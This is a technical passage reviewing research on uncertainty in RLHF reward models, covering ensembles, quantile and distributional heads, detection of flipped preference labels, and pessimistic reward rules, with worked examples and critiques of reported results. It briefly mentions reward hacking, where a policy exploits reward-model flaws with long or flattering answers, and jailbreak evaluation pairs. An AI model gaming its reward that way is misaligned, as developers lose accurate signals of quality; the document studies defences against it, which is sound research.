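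A different loss would make s meaningful. If training maximises the likelihood of the target under the head's normal distribution, the loss is, up to a constant,

(μ − t)²/(2s²) + log s

The first term penalises an s that is too small for the error, and the second penalises one that is unnecessarily large. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s² = (μ − t)², or the average squared error if many similar answers share the same s. Suppose the targets for one group of answers are all 4.5, while in another group half are 2.5 and half are 6.5. The best mean is 4.5 for both groups. The likelihood loss drives s towards 0 for the first group and 2 for the second, whereas BRME's loss drives it to 0 for both.

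Changing the loss alone wouldn't fix BRME, because its targets come from the first-stage model. If people are split 55 to 45 over a pair and the first-stage model has learned this accurately, the targets are 0.5 and −0.5 with no scatter. A head can match them exactly and output a tiny s even though people are almost evenly divided.

Yan and colleagues compared BRME's nominal reward with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each ranked correctly.

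| | General questions | Writing | Comprehension | Maths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 73.9 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 74.5 |
| BRME | 75.1 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 75.6 |

BRME is ahead in every category, but the overall gain is 1.1 percentage points. Each overall figure would have a sampling error of 1.4 points with 1,000 test pairs, or 0.4 with 10,000. The second stage of training could also produce a similar gain even if the standard deviations contributed nothing. A more direct test would check whether answers with a smaller s have smaller errors, or whether the head with the smallest s beats one picked at random.

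The researchers also report that BRME's rewards cover a wider range and that its normalised margins are larger, which they take as evidence that it is better at telling good answers from bad ones. The targets may explain much of the increase in both, because they push the rewards for answers in all clear pairs towards two values, α/2 and −α/2. Neither a wide range nor a large margin shows that an uncertainty estimate is accurate.

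### Which designs work best

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four designs under the same conditions, although heads that output a standard deviation aren't among them:

- 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen network
- 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with a linear head
- a Bayesian linear head on a frozen network
- a policy trained with DPO that computes its implicit reward 20 times, each time switching off a random part of its last hidden layer (a technique known as Monte Carlo dropout)

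The researchers trained each design on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork preference dataset (77,000) and the preference data for Tulu 3 (273,000), and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. They started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Because of limited computing resources, the researchers used the adapter and dropout designs only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

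An uncertainty-aware model should be confident when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the score intervals of the two answers don't overlap. If T and F are the shares of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the shares that are also confident, the main score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

This score can penalize a model for having a useful uncertainty estimate. For example, a model might rank 80% of pairs correctly and be confident on half of its right predictions but only a quarter of its wrong ones. It would score 0.34, while an equally accurate model with no uncertainty estimate would score 0.40 because it counts as confident on every pair. Limiting calibration error when choosing the settings offers some protection, and the paper acknowledges that its score involves trade-offs.

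The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the neural-network heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered most. The two designs with a frozen network did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network during training. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They conclude that most earlier work, which had started from general models, could have benefited from starting with a reward model instead.

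That advice has a drawback when labels may be corrupt. Heads on a frozen reward model can differ only in how they use its features, and in this case about 26 million earlier labels shaped those features. If those labels shared a bias, every head could inherit it, much as BRME's heads inherit the errors of the first-stage model.

The four designs differed less in calibration than in accuracy. For the general Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average for all four designs, and the error of the bounds was below 0.01. Across all settings, the bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the neural-network heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. A small bound error is easy to achieve because it counts only cases where the actual frequency falls outside the bounds, so bounds of 0 and 1 would score perfectly. The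 method also combines the highest plausible score for one answer with the lowest for the other, which makes the bounds wide when the two scores tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Quantile heads

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) describes another approach, called UARM, which trains the reward model on numerical ratings of single answers instead of preference pairs. The model predicts quantiles, which are values that a given share of ratings should fall below. For the 90% quantile, for example, the loss is 0.9 for each point a prediction is too low and 0.1 for each point it is too high. This loss is smallest when 90% of the ratings for similar answers lie below the prediction. UARM uses the predicted median as the reward.

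The quantiles divide the possible ratings into bands that should each contain the same share of them. UARM then sets aside 20% of the training data and finds how many neighbouring bands it needs to cover 90% of those ratings. It uses the same number of bands for every new answer, and the width of the interval they form is the uncertainty estimate. This adjustment is a form of conformal prediction. It guarantees that intervals cover at least 90% of new ratings on average, provided the new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but a policy in training gradually moves away from that distribution.

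The table compares UARM with other uncertainty methods on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. It gives R² on the half of the test answers each method was most confident about. The first row uses an ordinary model and a random half of the answers.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
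| Ensemble of separate models | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Clear | 0.521 | 0.770 | 0.940 |
| MCNF | 0.527 | 0.769 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM performs best on all three datasets, but only slightly better than the strongest alternatives on the first two. MCNF estimates the shape of the rating distribution with a normalizing flow, a type of neural network. Clear is designed to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

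These figures depend on the quality of both the uncertainty estimates and the predictions, so a method could score higher because it predicts ratings better on every answer. They also don't measure calibration directly. Each method chose a different half, and some halves were easier to predict. On UltraFeedback the mean squared error was 1.481 for the random half and 0.473 for the ensemble's half, mostly because the ensemble chose answers with similar ratings. The error and R² together imply that the ratings had a variance of about 3.4 in the random half and 1.3 in the ensemble's.

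The weak result for ensembles may be due more to the choice of test data than to the method. The spread between models mainly measures epistemic uncertainty, and test answers from the same source as the training data are mostly familiar. The remaining errors then come largely from noise in the ratings, which quantiles capture directly. Ensembles could outperform quantiles on unfamiliar answers, because the quantile loss does not train the model to widen its intervals when it has seen no similar examples.

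According to the abstract, UARM also reduces reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in the reward, and improves the trained policies. But the reported experiments cover only the reward model, and the conclusion lists broader tests of policy training as future work.

Unlike the *CleanRM* experiments, the UARM experiments did not add errors to the ratings. Random errors should widen UARM's intervals, since they scatter the ratings of similar answers. But if annotators rate every long answer two points too high, the quantiles for long answers all move up by two points and the intervals stay the same width.

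## Whether disagreement between heads reveals a bad label

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and random flips reverse 20% of the labels. A then wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 68%, of the recorded comparisons. The true margin is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, but a reward model that fits these labels learns log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, about 0.63 too small.

If several heads each get their own random sample of n labels for this pair, the standard deviation of their margins is roughly 1/√(n·q(1−q)), where q is the recorded share for A.

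| Labels per head | Spread with 20% flips | Spread without flips | Error in the margin caused by flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

More labels make the heads agree more closely, but on the wrong margin. With 50 labels per head, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the average runs from 0.15 to 1.36 and narrowly misses the true margin. With 500, it runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and misses by more. The flipped labels also slightly reduce the spread between heads, as they can with a Bayesian last layer.

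The example also makes ensembles look more effective than they are, because each head here has its own flipped labels, while the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles and of BRME all learn from the same ones.

A developer needs the flip rate to recover the 80%, but can't get it from the spread. The same 68% would result if there were no flips and 68% of people preferred A. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the flip rate by training it together with the reward model, freezing the reward model, and then re-estimating the flip rate and the scale of the scores on comparisons that the reward model hasn't seen. According to the paper, this works only for flip rates below one half. Like the log-odds check described earlier, it also depends on the reward model having the right form.

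### Shared mistakes and rare topics

The heads can agree on the wrong order as well as the wrong margin. Suppose there are no random flips, but half of the people who prefer A mark B because it is longer. A then wins only 40% of the recorded comparisons, a margin of −0.41. With 500 labels per head, the spread across heads is 0.09, so nearly every head ranks B first, and the heads agree more closely than they would if the labels were correct.

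Heads can disagree more on a rare topic, even when its labels are correct. If each head has only ten labels for the pair, all correct, the spread is roughly 0.8, about eight times the spread with 500 labels of which a fifth are flipped. A filter that removed the pairs with the most disagreement would keep the flipped labels, delete the correct ones, and leave even less data on the rare topic.

### How much reward models differ without added errors

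Disagreement could still be a warning sign of bad labels if ensembles trained on clean data reliably disagreed less. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much reward models disagree when nobody has tampered with the labels. They trained ten models independently on the same dataset, with the same settings and number of passes, and scored the answers in the four parts of RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the variance in scores across the ten models, averaged over the inputs in each part.

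| | Score of the better answer | Margin between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on this scale. Much of that variation comes from constants that each model adds to the scores of both answers, and these cancel in the margin, which is the difference between the two scores. As a result, ordinary chat has the least variation in single scores but the most in margins.

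Even after this correction, the average variance of the margins is 26 times higher for chat than for reasoning. All ten models learned from the same labels, including any mistakes in them, so the variation must come from the training process, such as random starting weights or the order of the data. A developer who flagged every pair above a fixed level of disagreement would therefore flag far more chat pairs than reasoning pairs, regardless of which labels were wrong.

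The low figure for reasoning doesn't prove accuracy either, because ten models that all gave both answers nearly the same score would also have margins with little variance.

### Voting against the label

A developer can compare the heads' average margin with the recorded label, rather than comparing the heads with one another, and suspect the label if the average is negative. This form of voting works best when the heads agree.

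In the example with random flips and 500 labels per head, almost all the heads rank A first, so the vote flags every label that favours B. These make up 32% of all labels. Half of them are flipped votes for A (80% × 20% = 16%) and half are honest votes for B (20% × 80% = 16%), so the precision, the share of flagged labels that are flips, is 50%. The recall, the share of flips that are flagged, is 80%, because the vote misses flipped votes for B, which are recorded as votes for A.

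If the developer reverses all the flagged labels, every label favours A. The 20% of people who prefer B are then all recorded wrongly, so 20% of the labels are wrong, the same share as before. The fitted margin also grows without limit, although the true margin is 1.39.

The result depends on how divided people are. These figures all assume 20% random flips and a vote that identifies the majority correctly:

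| People who truly prefer A | Labels flagged | Precision | Recall | Wrong labels after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 47% | 23% | 55% | 45% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 95% | 5% |

Reversing the flagged labels reduces errors only if the share of people who hold the minority preference is smaller than the flip rate. It helps a lot when nearly everyone agrees, but does serious harm when people are almost evenly split.

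Voting fails under the length bias. The heads rank B first, so the vote flags the 40% of labels that favour A, all of which are correct. Precision and recall are both zero, and reversing the flagged labels would remove the only evidence that anyone prefers A.

### Ten reward models vote on HH-RLHF

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give the best-known evidence for voting. They trained ten Llama 2 7B reward models on the HH-RLHF training pairs, shuffling the data order for each. They defined a pair's preference strength as its average margin across the ten models, and also calculated the standard deviation of those margins.

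About 25% of the training pairs had a negative preference strength, meaning that the ensemble ranked them opposite to the labels it was trained on. These pairs therefore include honest minority votes and the ensemble's own mistakes. R3M-DPO flagged 1.2% of the same dataset and Cleanlab flagged 39%, so such figures depend heavily on the method.

To check the vote, the researchers sorted the validation pairs by preference strength and compared GPT-4's labels with the originals in groups of 500. The labels matched for 95.6% of pairs in the highest group, 54.4% near zero, and only 16.4% in the lowest group. If GPT-4 was right each time, reversing the original labels would be correct for about 84% of the lowest group but only about half of the pairs near zero. The flagged quarter of the training data extends from the lowest strengths to near zero, so its overall precision is probably well below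 84%. GPT-4 may also share some of the reward models' biases, such as favoring certain formats, which would make the vote look more accurate than it is.

The spread was much less useful than the average. Wang and colleagues give three examples:

| Prompt | Average margin | Standard deviation | Their classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | incorrect label |
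| Setting up an outdoor running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | ambiguous |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | strong preference |

The models disagree most about the address, where the annotator was clearly right to prefer a refusal. When the researchers sorted the whole dataset by preference strength, the standard deviation was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends. They suggest that serious errors and strong preferences both make it harder for the models to agree. A simpler explanation is that some models use a wider range of scores than others. If the models' scales differ by about 10%, margins near 9 will vary by about 0.9, while margins near zero will hardly vary. Either way, a large spread doesn't distinguish a bad label from an obviously good one.

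### What reversing and smoothing the labels gained

Wang and colleagues then divided the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining tenths all gave useful models, although the tenth with the highest preference strength didn't give the best one. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths clearly improved the models trained on them. Label smoothing, which trains on a mixture of the recorded label and its opposite, also helped on the lowest tenth. The paper plots these gains as curves but doesn't give their size in the text.

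These results are weaker evidence of wrong labels than they seem. In the 80% example, a model trained only on the labels that favour B would rank B first and match just 32% of the recorded test labels. Reversing its training labels would raise that to 68%, even though half of the original labels were honest votes for B. Any group of labels chosen because it contradicts the majority will produce this pattern.

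The researchers also trained on the full dataset with suspect labels reversed or smoothed, and some versions used a loss that requires a larger margin for pairs with greater preference strength. The reward models trained without relabelling reached higher accuracy on the original validation labels, peaking at around 4,500 training steps. The models trained with corrected labels were more stable and better overall on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the original annotators agreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models trained without relabelling had overfitted to errors that also appear in the original validation set. That is plausible, but the results would look similar if relabelling had moved the reward away from the annotators' preferences and towards GPT-4's.

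In evaluations by GPT-4, policies trained on the corrected rewards were clearly better at handling harmful requests and improved less on ordinary ones. The tests used only about 100 prompts of each kind, so a win rate could easily be off by five percentage points.

When models vote on the same data they were trained on, their training also has to stop early. Wang and colleagues used a single pass and found that further passes raised accuracy on the training labels but not on the validation set. A model that has memorised a bad label gives it a positive margin, so the vote misses it. Training the voters on one part of the data and applying them to another avoids this problem.

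A vote may not need ten models. *RLTHF* (2025) trained one reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label to which that model gave a negative margin. It reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the same share as with ten voters, and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. On both datasets, DPO produced better policies from the labels after reversal than from the originals. *RLTHF* infers that the reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled. But more consistent labels are also easier to learn from, so a policy can improve on common requests even if the reversal deletes as many honest votes as it corrects flips. *RLTHF* treated the labels after reversal as the truth in all its experiments, so any bias in its reward model is built into the standard of comparison.

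Adding voters can make the result less accurate if most of them are poor. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) used a majority vote to combine four methods of scoring answers with small language models. Averaged over 13 models, the vote scored 20.4 on RewardBench 2, while the best single method scored 34.5. The paper tested scoring answers, not cleaning labels, but the same problem could arise if weak reward models vote on whether a label is right.

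### Finding labels that researchers flipped on purpose

Natural datasets don't mark which labels are wrong, so measuring precision and recall requires flipping some labels deliberately. Two studies have done this with methods other than ensembles, and their results suggest a baseline for ensembles to match.

One simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* flipped labels only on clear-cut pairs, those with a true margin of at least 3.5. The paper's method learns a weight for each pair and flags pairs with low weights. With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, it flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the clean pairs, and 91% of its flags were correct. Two competing methods flagged 15% and 35% of the clean pairs, so only 35% and 19% of their flags were correct.

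Precision depends on how common flips are, even if the detector stays the same. If 1% of pairs were flipped, a method that catches 95% of flips and wrongly flags 0.8% of clean pairs would have a precision of only about 55%. Real datasets also contain close calls, where flips are harder to detect. In the simulations, recall rose from 70% to 98% and precision from 83% to 94% as the flipped pairs became more clear-cut.

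*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looks for systematic corruption, which voting can't detect. The researchers flipped labels to favour longer answers in one dataset and sycophantic answers in another. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training pair helps or harms a model's performance on a chosen validation set. The validation sets favoured concise or less sycophantic answers, so they supplied information that the training labels lacked. Flipping the most harmful labels raised accuracy on these sets by up to 14% for length and 16% for sycophancy.

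The best results came from reversing 1.5 times as many labels as the researchers had corrupted, and accuracy then exceeded that of a model trained on the clean dataset. At least a third of those reversals must have changed labels that the researchers had not corrupted. This suggests that the procedure partly replaced one bias with its opposite, and that validation results improved as it did so. A developer could use the method to remove a known bias, but would need another test to decide when to stop reversing labels.

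### Predicting a spread of opinion

Many labels that contradict a vote reflect the labeler's real preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant for college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, while the few who need the grant prefer answers that include it. None of these labels is an error, but a vote would flag the minority's. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the user's income in this example.

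Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each answer a range of possible scores, to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. In one version, the scores for an answer follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two camps with opposite views. Both versions maximise the probability of the recorded labels. DPL's spread therefore responds to the labels, unlike the standard deviation in BRME.

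If the means for A and B differ by 1, a combined spread of 1.19 gives the true preference of 80%, and a spread of 2.14 gives the recorded 68%. Random flips can therefore look like extra disagreement between people. This one pair determines only the ratio of the gap to the spread, as with other heads that predict their own spread. If annotators reversed every label on the pair, the ratio would change sign but not size. DPL could then show the same amount of disagreement as for clean labels while giving the wrong answer a higher mean.

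Siththaranjan and colleagues state that DPL isn't meant to capture uncertainty from limited data. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty instead.

They tested DPL on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Combining the two sets without recording the criterion creates hidden context. The researchers measured its effect with r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

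| Training labels | Normal distribution | Separate score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions give a lower r² for the combined data, as they should. But they give very different values for the same dataset, so r² is hard to interpret without a comparison. On an unfamiliar dataset, a low value could come from mixed criteria, divided opinion or random flips. The experiments didn't include deliberately flipped labels.

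The predicted spread can still be useful when its cause is unknown. The researchers collected pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases. Ranking answers by DPL's average score was worse, at 30.5% for the normal distribution and 32.1% for separate levels. Ranking them by the score that only 1% of each answer's distribution falls below reduced these figures to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 66% in both cases, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Harmful answers to jailbreaks tend to score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, which gives them a wide range of scores and a low worst-case score.

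Later reward models also predict uncertainty for each answer. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) introduced two such models, URM and URME, to identify untrustworthy predictions, and used URM in RLHF and repeated rounds of DPO. In UARM, Pan and colleagues combine their quantile intervals with a variance that differs between answers, and use it to adjust how strongly each reward influences the policy.

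## Training the policy on a pessimistic reward

Ranking answers by a low percentile of their predicted scores made DPL less likely to prefer harmful ones. Policy training can use the same idea. When several heads score an answer, a pessimistic rule combines their scores into one reward that falls as the heads disagree more, so the policy gains less from answers that only some heads score highly. DPO has no separate reward to lower, so its pessimistic versions change the loss instead.

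### From several scores to one reward

Coste and colleagues compare three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble. Mean optimisation averages the scores and isn't pessimistic. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple c of the variance from the mean. The table applies all three to made-up scores from five heads, with c = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
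|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |

A and C have higher mean scores than B, but both pessimistic rules rank B first. This seems right for C, whose high mean probably comes from one head's mistake. It is less clearly right for A, where one low score outweighs four high ones.

The variance penalty gives C a reward of −6, although no head scored it below 0. If the fifth head's score rose from 10 to 12, the reward would fall to −9.1. In general, raising one head's score lowers the reward once that score is more than 1/(2c) above the mean. Taking the lowest score as the reward avoids this problem and needs no coefficient, but it ignores the other heads' scores.

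### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat an answer's reward as a random variable with distribution p, and imagine an adversary who can replace p with a worse distribution Q at a cost of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

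r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) } = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

The adversary's best choice is to multiply p by e^(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards, and then rescale it to sum to one. If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the exponent of the product is

−(r − μ)²/(2s²) − r/β = −(r − μ + s²/β)²/(2s²) − μ/β + s²/(2β²)

So Q is also normal, with the same spread and a mean that is lower by s²/β. The divergence between two normal distributions with equal spread is the squared distance between their means divided by 2s², so the adversary pays β · (s²/β)²/(2s²) = s²/(2β). Adding this cost to the lowered mean gives

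r̃ = μ − s²/β + s²/(2β) = μ − s²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2β). When β is very large, any change costs the adversary too much and r̃ is the mean. When β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score. For five heads that score an answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the exact formula and the variance penalty give:

| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
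|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18.00 |

At β = 0.1, the exact value is close to the lowest score, while the variance penalty is 16 points below it. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate much about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five heads.

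They also suggest setting c from β, the coefficient on the policy's penalty for leaving the reference model, so that developers needn't tune c. This is a choice of convenience, as they acknowledge, since the two coefficients do different jobs. The resulting penalty can also be very large. With β at 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it lowers the reward by 1.25, which divides the answer's odds under the optimal policy by about 270,000. Coste and colleagues used a β of 0.01 in their main policy training, which would set c at 50, but the c that worked best in their best-of-N tests was 0.5.

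Uncertainty about the reward doesn't alone imply pessimism. Hahami and colleagues start from a Bayesian view without an adversary and derive the opposite rule, μ + s²/(2β), which favours uncertain answers. Pessimism requires the extra assumption that overrating an answer does more harm than underrating it. The paper is purely theoretical, so this assumption needs experimental support.

### The worst head overall and the worst head for each answer

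The "worst case" across reward heads can be taken over the whole policy or for each answer separately. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and one head scores them 2 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 2. Each head's average is 1, so the policy's reward is 1 if training uses the head with the lowest average. If training instead uses the lowest score for each answer, both answers get 0, and the policy's reward is 0.

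The two rules can favour different policies. If both heads score a third answer 0.8, scoring policies by the worst single head favours mixing the first two answers, because the errors in their scores cancel in the average, while using the lowest score per answer favours the third. Using the lowest score per answer is more cautious, since the value it gives a policy never exceeds the value from the worst single head.

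Yan and colleagues, who introduced the five-head BRME reward model, define their objective as

λ · (performance under the nominal reward) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case performance)

The nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary RLHF with that reward. The worst-case formula takes the minimum outside the average over prompts and answers, so it selects the one head with the lowest average reward. But according to the paper's discussion of its experiments, taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards. This can only be true if the minimum is taken separately for each answer, because a single head's rewards keep their usual range. The experiments apparently used this per-answer minimum, though the paper has no pseudocode for the step.

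### How much the minimum narrows the rewards

Suppose five heads give independent scores from a standard normal distribution. The lowest score exceeds t only if all five do, which has probability (1 − Φ(t))⁵. Its density is 5φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))⁴, where φ is the normal density. Numerical integration gives a mean of −1.16 and a standard deviation of 0.67, so rewards that use the lowest score spread about a third less than those from a single head.

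The drop of 1.16 has no effect on the optimal policy if it is the same for every answer, because only differences between rewards matter. If the heads disagree more about some answers than others, the expected minimum is μ − 1.16s, so the rule works like a penalty on the standard deviation s. The penalty grows with the number of heads, from 0.56s for two to 1.54s for ten, so adding heads makes training more cautious even if the new heads are no better than the old ones.

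Yan and colleagues argue that a narrower range makes training more stable when the reward model is unreliable. To test this, they ran 200 steps of PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies on a reward, and drew each head's reward at random from a standard normal distribution, regardless of the answer. Performance fell on nearly every benchmark. It fell most with ordinary random rewards, less with the minimum of the random rewards, and least when every reward was zero.

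This fits the calculation, but it doesn't show that the minimum is better than other ways of combining the scores. The average of five independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of 0.45, so averaging should do even better in this test. Yan and colleagues didn't report that comparison. Real heads also produce correlated scores, and taking the minimum reduces only the variation they don't share. BRME's heads all learn to copy the same first-stage reward model, so their scores are probably highly correlated.

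### What the mixture gained with Llama 3

In their main experiment, Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO for 800 steps at six values of λ from 0 to 1. They tested the policies on 16 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. They report average gains over ordinary RLHF of 0.99% for λ = 0.4 and 1.40% for λ = 0.6 after 200 steps. After 800 steps, the reported gains were 2.42% for λ = 0.4 and 2.03% for λ = 0.6.

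These percentages are relative. The paper's full results give the following average gains in percentage points over the 15 benchmarks that measure accuracy:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 800 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

After 800 steps, the pure worst case (λ = 0) did almost as well as the best mixture. These long runs don't support Yan and colleagues' warning that a pure worst case is often too conservative.

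Nearly a third of the gain for λ = 0.4 comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Ordinary RLHF lowered accuracy there from 33.2% to 31.5%, while the mixture raised it to 36.2%. According to the text, the mixture also reduced the decline that ordinary RLHF caused on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The results after 800 steps show no such benefit, with accuracy at 63.8% before training, 63.6% after ordinary RLHF and 63.5% for both mixtures.

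The paper reports no repeated seeds, so it isn't clear how much of a one-point average gain would appear in a second run. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the same untrained model scores 61.7 in the results for 200 steps and 64.9 in those for 800 steps. This unexplained difference is as large as any gain from pessimism on the benchmark.

The benchmarks also don't measure whether people prefer the answers. They can show that pessimistic training does less damage to knowledge and reasoning, but a policy could exploit the reward with long, flattering answers and still do well on multiple-choice questions.

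Yan and colleagues also trained policies on the lowest and the highest of the five scores. Policies trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and those trained on the highest did better on three, with one tie. Yan and colleagues conclude that underrating answers is safer than overrating them. But if the heads disagreed equally about every answer, the two rules would shift all rewards by the same amount in opposite directions and should train equally good policies. The difference must come from answers on which the heads disagree more than usual, because the lowest score discourages the policy from giving them and the highest encourages it. The average is a more relevant comparison, since few developers would train on the highest score. Policies trained on the average fell between the other two and tended to decline late in training.

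None of these experiments adds wrong labels. The closest test is a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, in which all the labels are correct but cover only a few of the possible comparisons. A policy trained on one reward model missed the best answers, while a policy trained on a mixture of that model and the worst case of three more reward models found them. This is evidence that pessimism helps where data are missing, but it doesn't show whether pessimism helps where labels are wrong.

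### Pessimism with a quarter of the labels wrong

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers then mislabelled 25% of the pairs in one version of the dataset to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the resulting data. Because the large model can score any answer, they could check whether true quality fell as policy training continued.

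Best-of-N selection chose from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which is extreme optimisation against a reward model. With correct labels, all three ensemble rules (the mean, the lowest score and a variance penalty) gave final results about 30% above the average for single reward models. With 25% of labels wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward scale has no natural zero, and overoptimisation had also lowered the single models' results. The shape of the curves is better evidence. With wrong labels, the mean rule eventually led to lower quality as the number of answers grew, but the other two rules did not.

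The two pessimistic rules were less successful with PPO. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, they reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which clearly reduced quality. The main PPO comparison averages results over three seeds, while most of the other comparisons use one.

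Pessimism helps here even though all five models learned from the same wrong labels. Random flips shrink every margin, and pessimism can't restore the margins because all five models share this error. The flips also add noise, because a network that passes over the data five times, as these did, can partly memorise individual wrong labels. A policy can exploit the accidental errors that result in one model, but pessimism can remove much of this error because models with different seeds probably generalise from the wrong labels in different ways.

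The experiment therefore supports training on a pessimistic reward when preference labels are flipped at random. It doesn't test biased annotators, because the model that evaluates the results also produced the labels, apart from the added errors.

Running five reward models on every answer takes a lot of memory and compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reports similar performance from linear heads on a shared network, while using much less memory and time. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews earlier defences, including one that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement between scores to penalise.

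### Holding the policy back where scores are uncertain

A developer can also leave the reward as it is and make it harder for the policy to move towards uncertain answers. Ordinary training subtracts a multiple of log(π/π_ref) from each reward, with the same coefficient for every answer. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply this penalty by the variance of the answer's reward:

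reward − s² · log(π/π_ref)

Doubling an answer's probability incurs a penalty of 0.35 points when s² = 0.5 and 2.8 points when s² = 4. The policy can therefore still favour an uncertain answer, but only if the reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

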